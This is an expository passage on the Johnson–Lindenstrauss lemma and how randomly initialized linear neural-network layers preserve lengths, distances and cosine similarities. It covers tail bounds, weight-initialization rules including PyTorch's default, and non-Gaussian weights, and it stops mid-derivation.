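# Do random linear layers preserve the geometry of their inputs? The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and neural networks at initialization

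## A layer at initialization and what it means to preserve geometry

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the results on. Training almost always starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem about points in Euclidean space, helps describe what such a network does to its inputs before training. A random linear map into enough dimensions nearly preserves the distances between points, and a newly initialized layer without a nonlinearity is a random linear map. How much this implies about real networks depends on several conditions, which are easy to lose track of, partly because two different theorems are called by the lemma's name.

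### The layer and its random start

A layer with $d$ inputs and $N$ neurons has a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Its output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $b$ is a vector of $N$ biases and the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Row $j$ of $W$ holds the weights of neuron $j$. The number of neurons $N$ is the layer's width, and it is also the dimension of the output. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, name the ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, as the most popular activation function in deep learning. With the identity $\sigma(t)=t$ and zero biases, the layer does nothing but multiply by $W$.

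The reason for starting from random weights lies in the gradient formulas. Write $z_j$ for the weighted sum that enters neuron $j$, $a_k$ for the layer's $k$-th input, and $e_j$ for the derivative of the training loss with respect to $z_j$. Bandeira and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w_{jk}} = e_j\,a_k, \qquad e_j = \sigma'(z_j)\sum_i v_{ij}\,e'_i ,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ of the next layer and $e'_i$ is the corresponding derivative there. Now suppose two neurons start with equal incoming weights, equal biases and equal outgoing weights. They have the same $z$, hence the same $e$, hence the same gradient. Their outputs agree too, so their outgoing weights also receive equal updates. After the step the two neurons are still identical, and no number of further steps will separate them. A layer of a thousand such neurons computes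 one number a thousand times over. Random initialization, which means drawing all weights independently from a fixed distribution before training and without looking at the data, breaks the tie.

### Lengths, distances and angles

Take the vectors $x=(3,4)$ and $y=(5,0)$. The length of $x$ is $\|x\|=\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and $y$ also has length 5. The distance between them is the length of their difference $(-2,4)$, which is $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.47$. Their inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is $\langle x,y\rangle = 3\cdot 5+4\cdot 0=15$. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity

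$$\rho=\frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}=\frac{15}{25}=0.6 ,$$

which is the cosine of the angle $\theta\approx 53.1°$ between the two vectors. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Length has no effect on it. Replace $y$ by $(50,0)$ and $\rho$ is still 0.6, though the distance has grown to about 47.

One identity ties these quantities together:

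$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\langle x,y\rangle ,$$

or $20=25+25-30$ in the example. A map that keeps both lengths and the distance exactly therefore keeps the inner product and the angle as well.

### Three senses of "preserve"

An exact isometry keeps every distance. One example is the quarter turn of the plane that sends $x$ to $(-4,3)$ and $y$ to $(0,5)$. A linear layer with fewer neurons than inputs cannot be an exact isometry on the whole input space, because a matrix with more columns than rows sends some nonzero vector to zero. However, Bandeira and colleagues point out that $n$ points always lie in a subspace of dimension $n$, so projecting onto that subspace reduces the dimension to $n$ without changing the distances between the points. But finding the subspace requires looking at the data, which random initialization does not do.

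An approximate isometry multiplies each squared distance in a given set of points by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the squared distance of 20 may become anything from 18 to 22, so the distance itself may lie between 4.24 and 4.69. These bounds apply only within the given set, so the map may still send a nonzero vector outside it to zero. They cover lengths only if the set contains the origin, because a length is a distance from the origin. Some papers, such as Matoušek's *On variants of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, bound plain distances instead, which changes $\varepsilon$ by at most a constant factor.

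A map can also preserve geometry up to a common scale factor. Tripling every vector multiplies all squared distances by nine, so the map is far from an isometry, but it preserves every angle. The table shows what one map of each kind does to the example pair.

| Map | $\lVert x\rVert$ | $\lVert y\rVert$ | Distance | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 0.60 |
| Quarter turn | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 0.60 |
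| First coordinate × 1.04, second × 0.97 | 4.98 | 5.20 | 4.40 | 0.63 |
| Tripling | 15 | 15 | 13.42 | 0.60 |

The scale factor matters in practice for neural networks because whoever initializes the network chooses the variance of the weights. Multiplying all weights of a linear layer by the same positive number multiplies its outputs by that number but leaves the cosine similarity between any two outputs unchanged. With variance $1/N$, the expected squared length of the output equals the squared length of the input. With variance $1/d$, it is $N/d$ times the squared length of the input. The choice of variance therefore affects results about lengths but not results about angles in a linear layer.

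### The lemma, and its random-matrix version

Johnson and Lindenstrauss (1984), in *Extensions of Lipschitz Mappings into a Hilbert Space*, used the lemma to extend maps that stretch no distance by more than a fixed factor. They showed that such a map from $n$ points of a metric space into Hilbert space (Euclidean space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions) can be extended to the whole metric space while multiplying the factor by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, as Marcus and Pisier had conjectured. The logarithm comes from the lemma, which moves the $n$ image points into about $\log n$ dimensions with little distortion. In $k$ dimensions, the map can be extended one coordinate at a time, which multiplies the factor by at most $\sqrt{k}$. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference held at Yale in 1982, according to Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss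 Transforms*.

In words, any $n$ points in a Euclidean space have a copy in about $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions in which every pairwise squared distance is right to within a fraction $\varepsilon$. In symbols, for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and every set $X$ of $n$ points in $\mathbb{R}^d$ there is a map $f: X\to\mathbb{R}^N$, with $N$ of order $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$, such that for all $x,y\in X$

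$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2\;\le\;\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

The bound does not depend on the original dimension $d$, so ten thousand points need the same target dimension whether they start in a hundred thousand dimensions or a billion.

This is an existence statement. It promises a good map for each set of points and leaves open how anyone would find it. The map need not even be random. Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, give the example of the origin together with the standard basis vectors. For that set, a construction from error-correcting codes uses no randomness at all, and for small $\varepsilon$ it needs fewer dimensions than the lemma allows. A layer at initialization is nothing like that, since nobody has fitted its matrix to the data. What applies to it is a separate statement,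 the distributional Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there is a probability distribution over linear maps $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^N$, with $N$ of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, such that for every $x\in\mathbb{R}^d$

$$\Pr\Big[\,\big|\,\|f(x)\|^2-\|x\|^2\,\big|\le\varepsilon\|x\|^2\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

The words "for every $x$" come before the probability, so the bound applies to each vector separately. If we fix a vector and then draw the map, the map distorts that vector's length too much with probability at most $\delta$. The same map may still distort some other vector's length too much.

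The existence lemma follows from applying the distributional one, with $\delta=1/n^2$, to the $n(n-1)/2$ differences $x-y$. By the union bound (the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances), the probability that the map distorts any distance too much is below one half, so a good map exists. All known proofs take this route, according to *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2016). This may be why the two statements often share a name, which Larsen and Nelson warn about. They also stress that the random map is chosen "completely obliviously of the input vectors", so the result can be used for a network whose weights are drawn before it receives any data.

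One gap remains before the lemma reaches a neural network. The distributional lemma asserts that some distribution works, and the one in the 1984 proof was a projection onto a random subspace. The rows of that matrix are perpendicular to one another, so its entries are not independent, whereas a layer's initial weights usually are. Matoušek credits Indyk and Motwani with the observation that the perpendicularity is unnecessary: independent standard normal entries do the job. Divide them by $\sqrt N$ and they have variance $1/N$, which is exactly the linear layer described above. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (2025) gives this version in the form

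$$\Pr\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\|x\|^2\le\|Wx\|^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\|x\|^2\Big]\;\ge\;1-2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{N}{4}\,(\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3)\Big)$$

and uses it to work out how wide a network must be for random initialization to preserve graph structures in the data. It cites the 1984 paper for the theorem, which is common practice and a little generous.

### The claim about neural networks

The version to examine here comes from Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*. They consider one fully connected layer, meaning one in which every neuron receives every input, with identity activation and independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and variance $1/N$. Let $\rho_{\text{in}}$ be the cosine similarity of two inputs and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ that of the two outputs. Then, for some absolute constant $c$,

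$$\Pr\big[\,|\rho_{\text{out}}-\rho_{\text{in}}|<\varepsilon\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad N>\frac{c\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the pair with $\rho_{\text{in}}=0.6$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.05$, the outputs have a cosine similarity between 0.55 and 0.65 in all but a fraction $\delta$ of random draws. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many neurons, while cutting the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number required. Because $c$ is unspecified, the formula shows how the width must grow but not how many neurons a particular layer needs.

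Nachum and colleagues describe the lemma as preserving the distance between "any two points" with probability at least $1-\delta$, and they speak of an isometric embedding of the dataset. Since their bound on $N$ doesn't depend on $n$, "any two points" must mean any one pair chosen before the weights are drawn. Covering all pairs in a dataset at once takes a width that grows with $\log n$. The claim is also about cosines, so deriving it from a lemma about distances takes another step.

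As for why anyone should care, the later layers have only this layer's output to work with. If two images come out as almost the same vector, the network starts training with almost the same response to both. The gradient formula makes this more precise. Let $a(x)$ be the layer's output for a training example $x$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on that example changes the weights into neuron $j$ of the next layer by $-\eta\,e_j\,a(x)$. For some other example $y$, the weighted sum at that neuron then shifts by

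$$-\eta\,e_j\,\langle a(x),a(y)\rangle .$$

So the inner product of the two outputs determines how far an update made for $x$ also moves the response to $y$. If the outputs are perpendicular, the update doesn't change that neuron's response to $y$. If they are identical, the update moves both responses equally and does not separate them. A layer that nearly preserves inner products gives the next layer roughly the same similarities as the raw inputs, whether or not those similarities are useful. For example, two photographs of different animals against the same green lawn may have very similar pixel values, and a random linear layer will keep them similar. Random ReLU layers instead reduce the angles between inputs, and Nachum and colleagues argue that a deep stack of them collapses the data towards a single line, a poor starting point for training.

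The claim applies to a single fully connected layer with identity activation, no biases, and a width above the stated threshold. The weights are untrained, independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/N$, and the two inputs are nonzero and chosen without reference to the weights. Biases are excluded because adding the same vector to both outputs generally changes the cosine of the angle between them. It doesn't change their distance, because the vector cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.

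## Why a random Gaussian layer keeps lengths

The claim about random linear layers rests on the fact that a layer with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and variance $1/N$ probably changes the length of a given vector only slightly. The proof is short and mainly uses the rule that a sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

### From one neuron to N

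We fix a nonzero input $x$ before drawing the weights. Neuron $j$ outputs $z_j=\sum_k w_{jk}x_k$. Each term is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $x_k^2/N$, so $z_j$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\|x\|^2/N$. For $x=(3,4)$, the variance is $25/N$. A single neuron's output may be near zero even when $x$ is long, so an accurate estimate of length requires many neurons.

Write $z_j=\|x\|\,g_j/\sqrt N$, where $g_j$ is a standard normal variable. Different neurons have separate rows of weights, so the $g_j$ are independent, and the ratio of squared lengths is

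$$R=\frac{\|Wx\|^2}{\|x\|^2}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N g_j^2 .$$

By definition, the sum on the right has the chi-squared distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom. A standard normal variable has $\mathbb{E}[g^2]=1$ and $\mathbb{E}[g^4]=3$, so each $g_j^2$ has mean 1 and variance $3-1=2$. $R$ is the average of $N$ of these terms, so it has mean 1 and variance $2/N$.

With $N=1000$, the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{0.002}$, or about 4.5%. The relative error in the length itself is about half that, because $\sqrt{1+t}\approx 1+t/2$ for small $t$. The vector $(3,4)$ therefore comes out with length 5, give or take 0.11.

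### The tail bound

The standard deviation describes the typical error, but a dataset of ten thousand points has about fifty million pairs, so rare errors matter too. By Chebyshev's inequality, the variance gives the bound $\Pr[|R-1|\ge\varepsilon]\le 2/(N\varepsilon^2)$, which only halves when the width doubles. We can get a much tighter bound from the chi-squared distribution. The derivation below follows *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) up to the last inequality.

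Take any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1/2. The event $R\ge 1+\varepsilon$ is the same as the event $e^{\lambda NR}\ge e^{\lambda(1+\varepsilon)N}$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative variable reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. Hence

$$\Pr[R\ge 1+\varepsilon]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda NR}\big]}{e^{\lambda(1+\varepsilon)N}}\;=\;(1-2\lambda)^{-N/2}\,e^{-\lambda(1+\varepsilon)N}.$$

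The equality holds because the neurons are independent, so the expectation is a product of $N$ equal factors $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda g^2}]=(1-2\lambda)^{-1/2}$. Since $\lambda$ is free, choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, $\lambda=\varepsilon/(2(1+\varepsilon))$. This leaves

$$\big((1+\varepsilon)e^{-\varepsilon}\big)^{N/2}=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac N2\big(\varepsilon-\ln(1+\varepsilon)\big)\Big).$$

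Bandeira and colleagues reach the same expression for projections onto random subspaces and simplify it with $\ln(1+\varepsilon)\le\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2/2+\varepsilon^3/3$. For the lower side, the same steps with $e^{-\lambda NR}$ give $\big((1-\varepsilon)e^{\varepsilon}\big)^{N/2}$, which is at most $\exp(-N\varepsilon^2/4)$ and so smaller than the bound for the upper side. Adding the two sides gives

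$$\Pr\big[\,|R-1|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\;\le\;2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac N2\Big(\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\tfrac{\varepsilon^3}{3}\Big)\Big).$$

Ghojogh and colleagues use a slightly cruder inequality for the logarithm and get the bound already quoted from *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow*, which is looser by a factor of two at $N=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$. The table compares both kinds of bound with the actual chi-squared probabilities for a layer of 1000 neurons.

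| Error $\varepsilon$ in squared length | Chebyshev bound | Exponential bound | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | above 100% | 26% |
| 10% | 20% | 19% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 5% | 0.034% | 0.0013% |

The exponential bound is useful because it falls quickly as width increases, though it is useless at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and pessimistic everywhere else. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, increasing the width from 1000 to 2000 neurons lowers the bound from 0.034% to about 0.000006%, while Chebyshev's bound falls from 5% to 2.5%.

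The layer is linear, so $Wx-Wy=W(x-y)$, and the bound on lengths also covers distances when applied to the fixed vector $x-y$. For $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$, the squared distance is 20, and the squared distance between the outputs of a layer of 1000 neurons has mean 20 and standard deviation of about 0.9. The errors in $\|x\|$, $\|y\|$ and $\|x-y\|$ are dependent because all three come from the same weights, but the union bound doesn't require independence. The probability that any of the three squared lengths changes by more than 20% is therefore at most $3\times0.034\%$, or about 0.1%.

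### Why the input dimension drops out

The bound does not depend on $d$, because the first step combined the $d$ products $w_{jk}x_k$ into one Gaussian variable whose variance depends on $x$ only through its length. The vector $(5,0)$, the vector $(3,4)$ and a vector with a million coordinates of 0.005 each all have length 5, so their outputs have the same distribution. Rotating the input does not change the output distribution of a Gaussian weight matrix, so it doesn't matter how the length is spread over the coordinates. The dimension still affects the amount of computation, because the layer performs $Nd$ multiplications.

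Independent weights do waste something when $N$ is close to $d$. For the random-subspace projection of the 1984 proof, suitably rescaled, the variance of $R$ is

$$\frac2N\cdot\frac{d-N}{d+2}.$$

This variance reaches zero at $N=d$, where the projection keeps the whole space. A Gaussian layer with $N=d$ still has a variance of $2/N$. When $d$ is much larger than $N$, the two variances are nearly equal.

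### Fan-in or fan-out

Everything above assumes that the weights have variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the layer's number of outputs (its fan-out). Weights of variance $v$ multiply the expected squared length by $Nv$, so only $v = 1/N$ preserves it. But most of the usual rules for initializing networks make the variance proportional to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs (the fan-in).

Glorot and Bengio (2010) explain why in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. They wanted each activation to have the same variance in every layer. A neuron's output has variance $v\|x\|^2$, which is $dv$ times the mean square of the input's coordinates, so the activations keep their size when $v=1/d$. This rule is often named after Yann LeCun. Gradients travel backward through the transposed matrix, from $N$ coordinates to $d$, so by the same reasoning their coordinates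 keep their size when $v=1/N$. Both conditions can hold only if $d=N$, so Glorot and Bengio proposed the compromise $v=2/(d+N)$.

A weight variance of $1/N$ keeps the length of the whole vector in the forward pass and the size of individual gradient coordinates in the backward pass. With $1/d$, the forward pass keeps the size of individual coordinates and the backward pass keeps the length of the whole gradient. Keeping length is different from keeping coordinate size because a vector's squared length is the sum of its squared coordinates, and the layer changes how many coordinates there are.

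A small transformer language model can have a layer with 768 inputs and 3072 neurons. If the weights have variance $1/d$, the expected squared length grows by a factor of $3072/768=4$, so lengths double, with a random error of about 1.3%. The weight matrix is exactly twice a matrix with variance $1/N$, so it gives the same angles as that matrix and the result about cosines applies unchanged.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) derives $v=2/d$ for ReLU networks. If a neuron's weighted sum is symmetric around zero, ReLU halves its mean square, and the factor of 2 in the next layer's weight variance compensates. The paper also uses $2/d$ in the first layer, although no ReLU precedes it, because a single extra factor of 2 does little harm.

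A stray factor in every layer compounds with depth. If each layer scales the signal by $\beta$, then $L$ layers scale it by $\beta^L$. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* compares $2/d$ with the linear rule $1/d$ on image-recognition networks with ReLU. At 14 layers the error rates were nearly equal, at 33.82% and 33.90% respectively. At 22 layers both versions trained, but the one with $2/d$ began to improve sooner. At 30 layers the network with $1/d$ did not learn at all. This is consistent with a factor of $1/\sqrt2$ per layer, which over 30 layers makes the signal about 33,000 times too small.

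The two 30-layer networks in that comparison differed in the scale of their weights. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and the biases start at zero, so both networks began with essentially the same distribution of angles between their outputs. One trained and the other stalled, which shows that preserving angles doesn't make up for a bad scale.

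Unequal widths are less dangerous than a constant factor at every layer. Under the $1/d$ rule, a linear layer multiplies squared lengths by $N/d$. Each layer's fan-out is the next layer's fan-in, so the intermediate widths cancel in a chain of layers, and the total factor is the last width divided by the first. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* uses a similar cancellation to conclude that either the fan-in or the fan-out version of its rule is enough on its own.

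### What PyTorch does by default

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, does not use any of these rules by default. Its *Linear* page gives the default weights as uniform between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$. A uniform variable between $-a$ and $a$ has variance $a^2/3$, so here $v=1/(3d)$, and the layer multiplies lengths by about $\sqrt{N/(3d)}$. A square layer therefore shrinks vectors to about 58% of their length. The default preserves lengths only when the layer has three times as many outputs as inputs.

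The table gives the approximate factor by which each rule multiplies lengths in a linear layer without biases.

| Rule | Variance | 768 → 3072 | 768 → 768 | 3072 → 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | $1/N$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fan-in (LeCun) | $1/d$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compromise (Glorot) | $2/(d+N)$ | 1.26 | 1 | 0.63 |
| ReLU rule (He) | $2/d$ | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| PyTorch default | $1/(3d)$ | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

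PyTorch's default is easy to mistake for He's rule because, in *Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear*, the layer calls a function named `kaiming_uniform_`. But it sets the parameter $a=\sqrt5$. By the formulas in PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019), this gives a gain of $\sqrt{2/(1+5)}=\sqrt{1/3}$ and a range of $\pm\sqrt{1/3}\cdot\sqrt{3/d}=\pm1/\sqrt d$, so the variance is one sixth of He's. In the PyTorch forum thread *Why the default negative_slope for kaiming_uniform initialization of Convolution and Linear layers*, one user replies that, as they understand it, the $\sqrt5$ only reproduces an older default through the newer function. The older rule certainly existed. Glorot and Bengio used the same uniform distribution as their baseline in 2010 and called it a "commonly used heuristic". They designed their own rule to replace it because gradients shrank on their way back through the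 layers.

PyTorch also draws the biases at random, from the same range as the weights. The expected squared length of the output becomes

$$\frac{N}{3d}\,\big(\|x\|^2+1\big),$$

exactly as if the input had one extra coordinate fixed at 1. For an input with 768 coordinates of size around 1, the extra term is negligible. For an input of length 1, the bias contributes as much as the input does, and two perpendicular inputs of length 1 leave a wide layer with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Anyone who wants the layer of the lemma in PyTorch can call `kaiming_normal_` with the mode `fan_out` and the nonlinearity `linear`, which gives Gaussian weights of variance $1/N$, and switch the bias off.

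### Weights that are not Gaussian

The chi-squared argument does not cover PyTorch's uniform weights, because a weighted sum of uniform variables is not exactly Gaussian. But Ghojogh and colleagues' calculation of the mean of the squared distance requires only that the weights be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance $1/N$. So $R$ still has mean 1, and the remaining question is how much it fluctuates.

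For independent weights, the answer depends on the kurtosis $\kappa=\mathbb{E}[w^4]/\mathbb{E}[w^2]^2$, which is large when a distribution produces rare but large values. Expanding the fourth power of a neuron's output gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\frac1N\big[\,2+(\kappa-3)\,q\,\big],\qquad q=\frac{\sum_k x_k^4}{\|x\|^4}.$$

The number $q$ measures how concentrated the input is. It equals 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero and $1/d$ if all coordinates have the same size. Gaussian weights have $\kappa=3$, so the second term vanishes and $q$ has no effect. The table shows the standard deviation of $R$ for 1000 neurons and 1000 inputs. In the two sparse rows, the nonzero weights have equal size and random signs.

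| Weights | $\kappa$ | Input with one nonzero coordinate | Input with equal coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Uniform | 1.8 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Random signs, $\pm1/\sqrt N$ | 1 | 0% | 4.5% |
| Each weight zero with probability 2/3 | 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Each weight zero with probability 99% | 100 | 31% | 4.6% |

Uniform and random-sign weights preserve lengths slightly better than Gaussian ones. With random signs and the input $(3,4)$, each neuron outputs $\pm7/\sqrt N$ or $\pm1/\sqrt N$ with equal probability, and the squares $49/N$ and $1/N$ average to the required $25/N$.

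The tail bound carries over too. Dimitris Achlioptas proved in 2003 that random signs, and weights that are zero with probability two thirds, satisfy the Gaussian bound with the same constants. One way to see the upper half is to write $s=\sqrt N z_j/\|x\|$ for a neuron's standardized output. For the uniform, random-sign and two-thirds-zero weights one can check that $\mathbb{E}[e^{ts}]\le e^{t^2/2}$ for every $t$, where a standard normal variable would give equality. Now bring in an independent standard normal variable $g$:

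$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda s^2}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\sqrt{2\lambda}\,g\,s}\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda g^2}\big]=(1-2\lambda)^{-1/2}.$$

This is the factor from the Gaussian proof, and the remaining steps are the same. The lower half needs only $\mathbb{E}[s^4]\le3$, which all three satisfy. PyTorch's default weights therefore obey the same bound after we divide the squared length by $N/(3d)$. Matoušek's paper on variants of the lemma covers all independent weights whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, with a constant that grows as the tails get heavier.

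Very sparse weights can fail to preserve length. Bandeira and colleagues consider a matrix with a single nonzero entry of size $\sqrt{d/N}$ in each row, at a random position. The mean of $R$ is still exactly 1. But suppose the layer has 10,000 inputs and 1000 neurons, and the input is a one-hot vector, with a single 1 among zeros, as in a simple encoding of words. With probability 90%, no neuron is connected to the nonzero coordinate and the output is zero. Otherwise the squared length is at least ten times too large. They fix this by flipping the signs of the input's coordinates at random and then applying a Fourier or Hadamard transform, which very probably spreads the length over all coordinates before the sparse matrix samples them. For a suitably chosen width, this restores the guarantee for each fixed input, and the whole map takes on the order of $d\log d+N$ operations, compared with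 $Nd$ for a dense layer.

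## Inner products and cosine similarities

A random linear layer nearly preserves inner products as well as lengths, because an inner product is a combination of squared lengths. This is the polarization identity:

$$\langle x,y\rangle=\tfrac14\big(\|x+y\|^2-\|x-y\|^2\big).$$

For $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$ it gives $(80-20)/4=15$. The outputs obey the same identity, since $Wx\pm Wy=W(x\pm y)$. Suppose $x$ and $y$ have length 1 and the layer changes the squared lengths of $x+y$ and $x-y$ by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. The inner product then changes by at most

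$$\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\big(\|x+y\|^2+\|x-y\|^2\big)=\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\big(2\|x\|^2+2\|y\|^2\big)=\varepsilon .$$

For vectors of other lengths, the same argument applied to $x/\|x\|$ and $y/\|y\|$ gives an error of at most $\varepsilon\|x\|\|y\|$. *Dimensionality Reduction of Affine Variational Inequalities Using Random Projections* (2014) gives this form of the result, with a failure probability of at most $4\exp(-\frac N2(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}))$. This is twice the bound for a single length, because the argument requires two lengths to be approximately preserved.

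The vector $x+y$ is the difference between $x$ and $-y$, and a dataset rarely contains the negatives of its points. If we control only the distances within the dataset and to the origin, we can use $2\langle x,y\rangle=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-\|x-y\|^2$ instead. The worst-case error for unit vectors is then $(2-\rho)\varepsilon$. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) uses this identity with a map fitted to the points. The result establishes that the minimum storage needed to recover every inner product among $n$ points of the unit ball to within $\varepsilon$ is of order $n\log(2+\varepsilon^2n)/\varepsilon^2$ bits, when the points have enough dimensions and $\varepsilon$ lies between $2/\sqrt n$ and $1/2$.

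Cosines need one more division. Suppose the squared lengths of the unit vectors $x$ and $y$ also change by at most $\varepsilon$. The product $D$ of the two output lengths then lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the output inner product is $\rho+e$ with $|e|\le\varepsilon$. Hence

$$|\rho_{\text{out}}-\rho|=\frac{|e+\rho(1-D)|}{D}\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The layer now has to approximately preserve four lengths, so the failure probability is at most $8\exp(-\frac N2(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}))$. Solving for $N$ gives a width of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, which proves the claim of Nachum and colleagues. But the argument is crude, because it gives cosines an error bound twice as large as the one for inner products, although the actual errors in cosines are never much larger than those in inner products and are often far smaller.

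### The typical error of an inner product

To find the typical error, split $y$ into a part along $x$ and a part perpendicular to it. For unit vectors this means $y=\rho x+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,r$, where $r$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $x$. Write $Wx=g/\sqrt N$ and $Wr=h/\sqrt N$. The entries of $g$ and $h$ are standard normal, and $g$ and $h$ are independent because $x$ and $r$ are perpendicular. Up to the factor $\sqrt N$, neuron $j$ therefore responds to the two inputs with

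$$g_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho\,g_j+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,h_j ,$$

which are two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. Their product has mean $\rho$ and variance $1+\rho^2$. Averaging over $N$ independent neurons and restoring the lengths gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\langle Wx,Wy\rangle=\frac{\|x\|^2\|y\|^2+\langle x,y\rangle^2}{N}.$$

When $y=x$, this variance is $2\|x\|^4/N$, as already found for squared lengths. For the vectors $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$, whose inner product is 15, and a layer of 1000 neurons, the variance is $(625+225)/1000=0.85$. The inner product after the layer therefore has mean 15 and standard deviation about 0.92.

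Tadić, Becker and Neville (2025), in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, use the same decomposition and also derive a tail bound. For unit vectors, the inner product is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2\exp(-N\varepsilon^2/(4+4\varepsilon))$. At $N=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$ this is 0.048%, compared with 0.069% from polarization. The improvement is larger when $\rho$ is known. For perpendicular inputs, for example, their bound falls to about 0.00001%. The polarization bound is looser because it allows for the errors in $\|x+y\|^2$ and $\|x-y\|^2$ both reaching their limits with opposite signs. This is rare when $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular unit vectors, because $x+y$ and $x-y$ are then perpendicular too, which makes the two errors independent.

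Kabán's *Improved bounds on the dot product under random projection* (2015) shows that random projections preserve inner products even when the angle is obtuse, which some earlier papers suggested might not be true. The reason is that replacing $y$ with $-y$ flips the sign of the inner product before and after the layer but leaves the size of the error unchanged.

Non-Gaussian weights add a term $(\kappa-3)\sum_k x_k^2y_k^2$ to the numerator of the variance, where $\kappa$ is again the kurtosis. The sum is zero for two different one-hot vectors and about $1/d$ for unit vectors spread evenly over $d$ coordinates, so the term matters only when both inputs are concentrated on the same few coordinates.

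### Why cosines are more accurate

Suppose both inputs are the same unit vector. The inner product of the outputs is then a squared length, with a typical error of 4.5% for 1000 neurons. *Sign-Full Random Projections* (Li, 2019) calls this behaviour "disappointing", because one should be able to estimate the similarity of identical vectors without error. Dividing the inner product by both output lengths gives the cosine, which is exactly 1 for every draw of the weights.

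We can follow the cancellation exactly. Let $A$ be the length of $g$. Split $h$ into its component $m$ along $g$, which is a standard normal number, and a perpendicular remainder of length $B$, where $B^2$ is chi-squared with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. The output for $y$ is then proportional to a vector with component $\rho A+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,m$ along the output for $x$ and component $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,B$ across it. The ratio of the two components is the cotangent of the output angle:

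$$\cot\theta_{\text{out}}=\frac AB\,\cot\theta_{\text{in}}+\frac mB .$$

This is a rearranged form of a representation that Tadić and colleagues prove. Both $A$ and $B$ are close to $\sqrt N$, so $A/B$ misses 1 by about $1/\sqrt N$, and $m/B$ is also of size $1/\sqrt N$. Since $A$, $B$ and $m$ are independent, the cotangent has variance of about $(1+\cot^2\theta)/N=1/(N\sin^2\theta)$. A small change in the cotangent changes the angle by $\sin^2\theta$ times as much and the cosine by $\sin^3\theta$ times as much. Therefore

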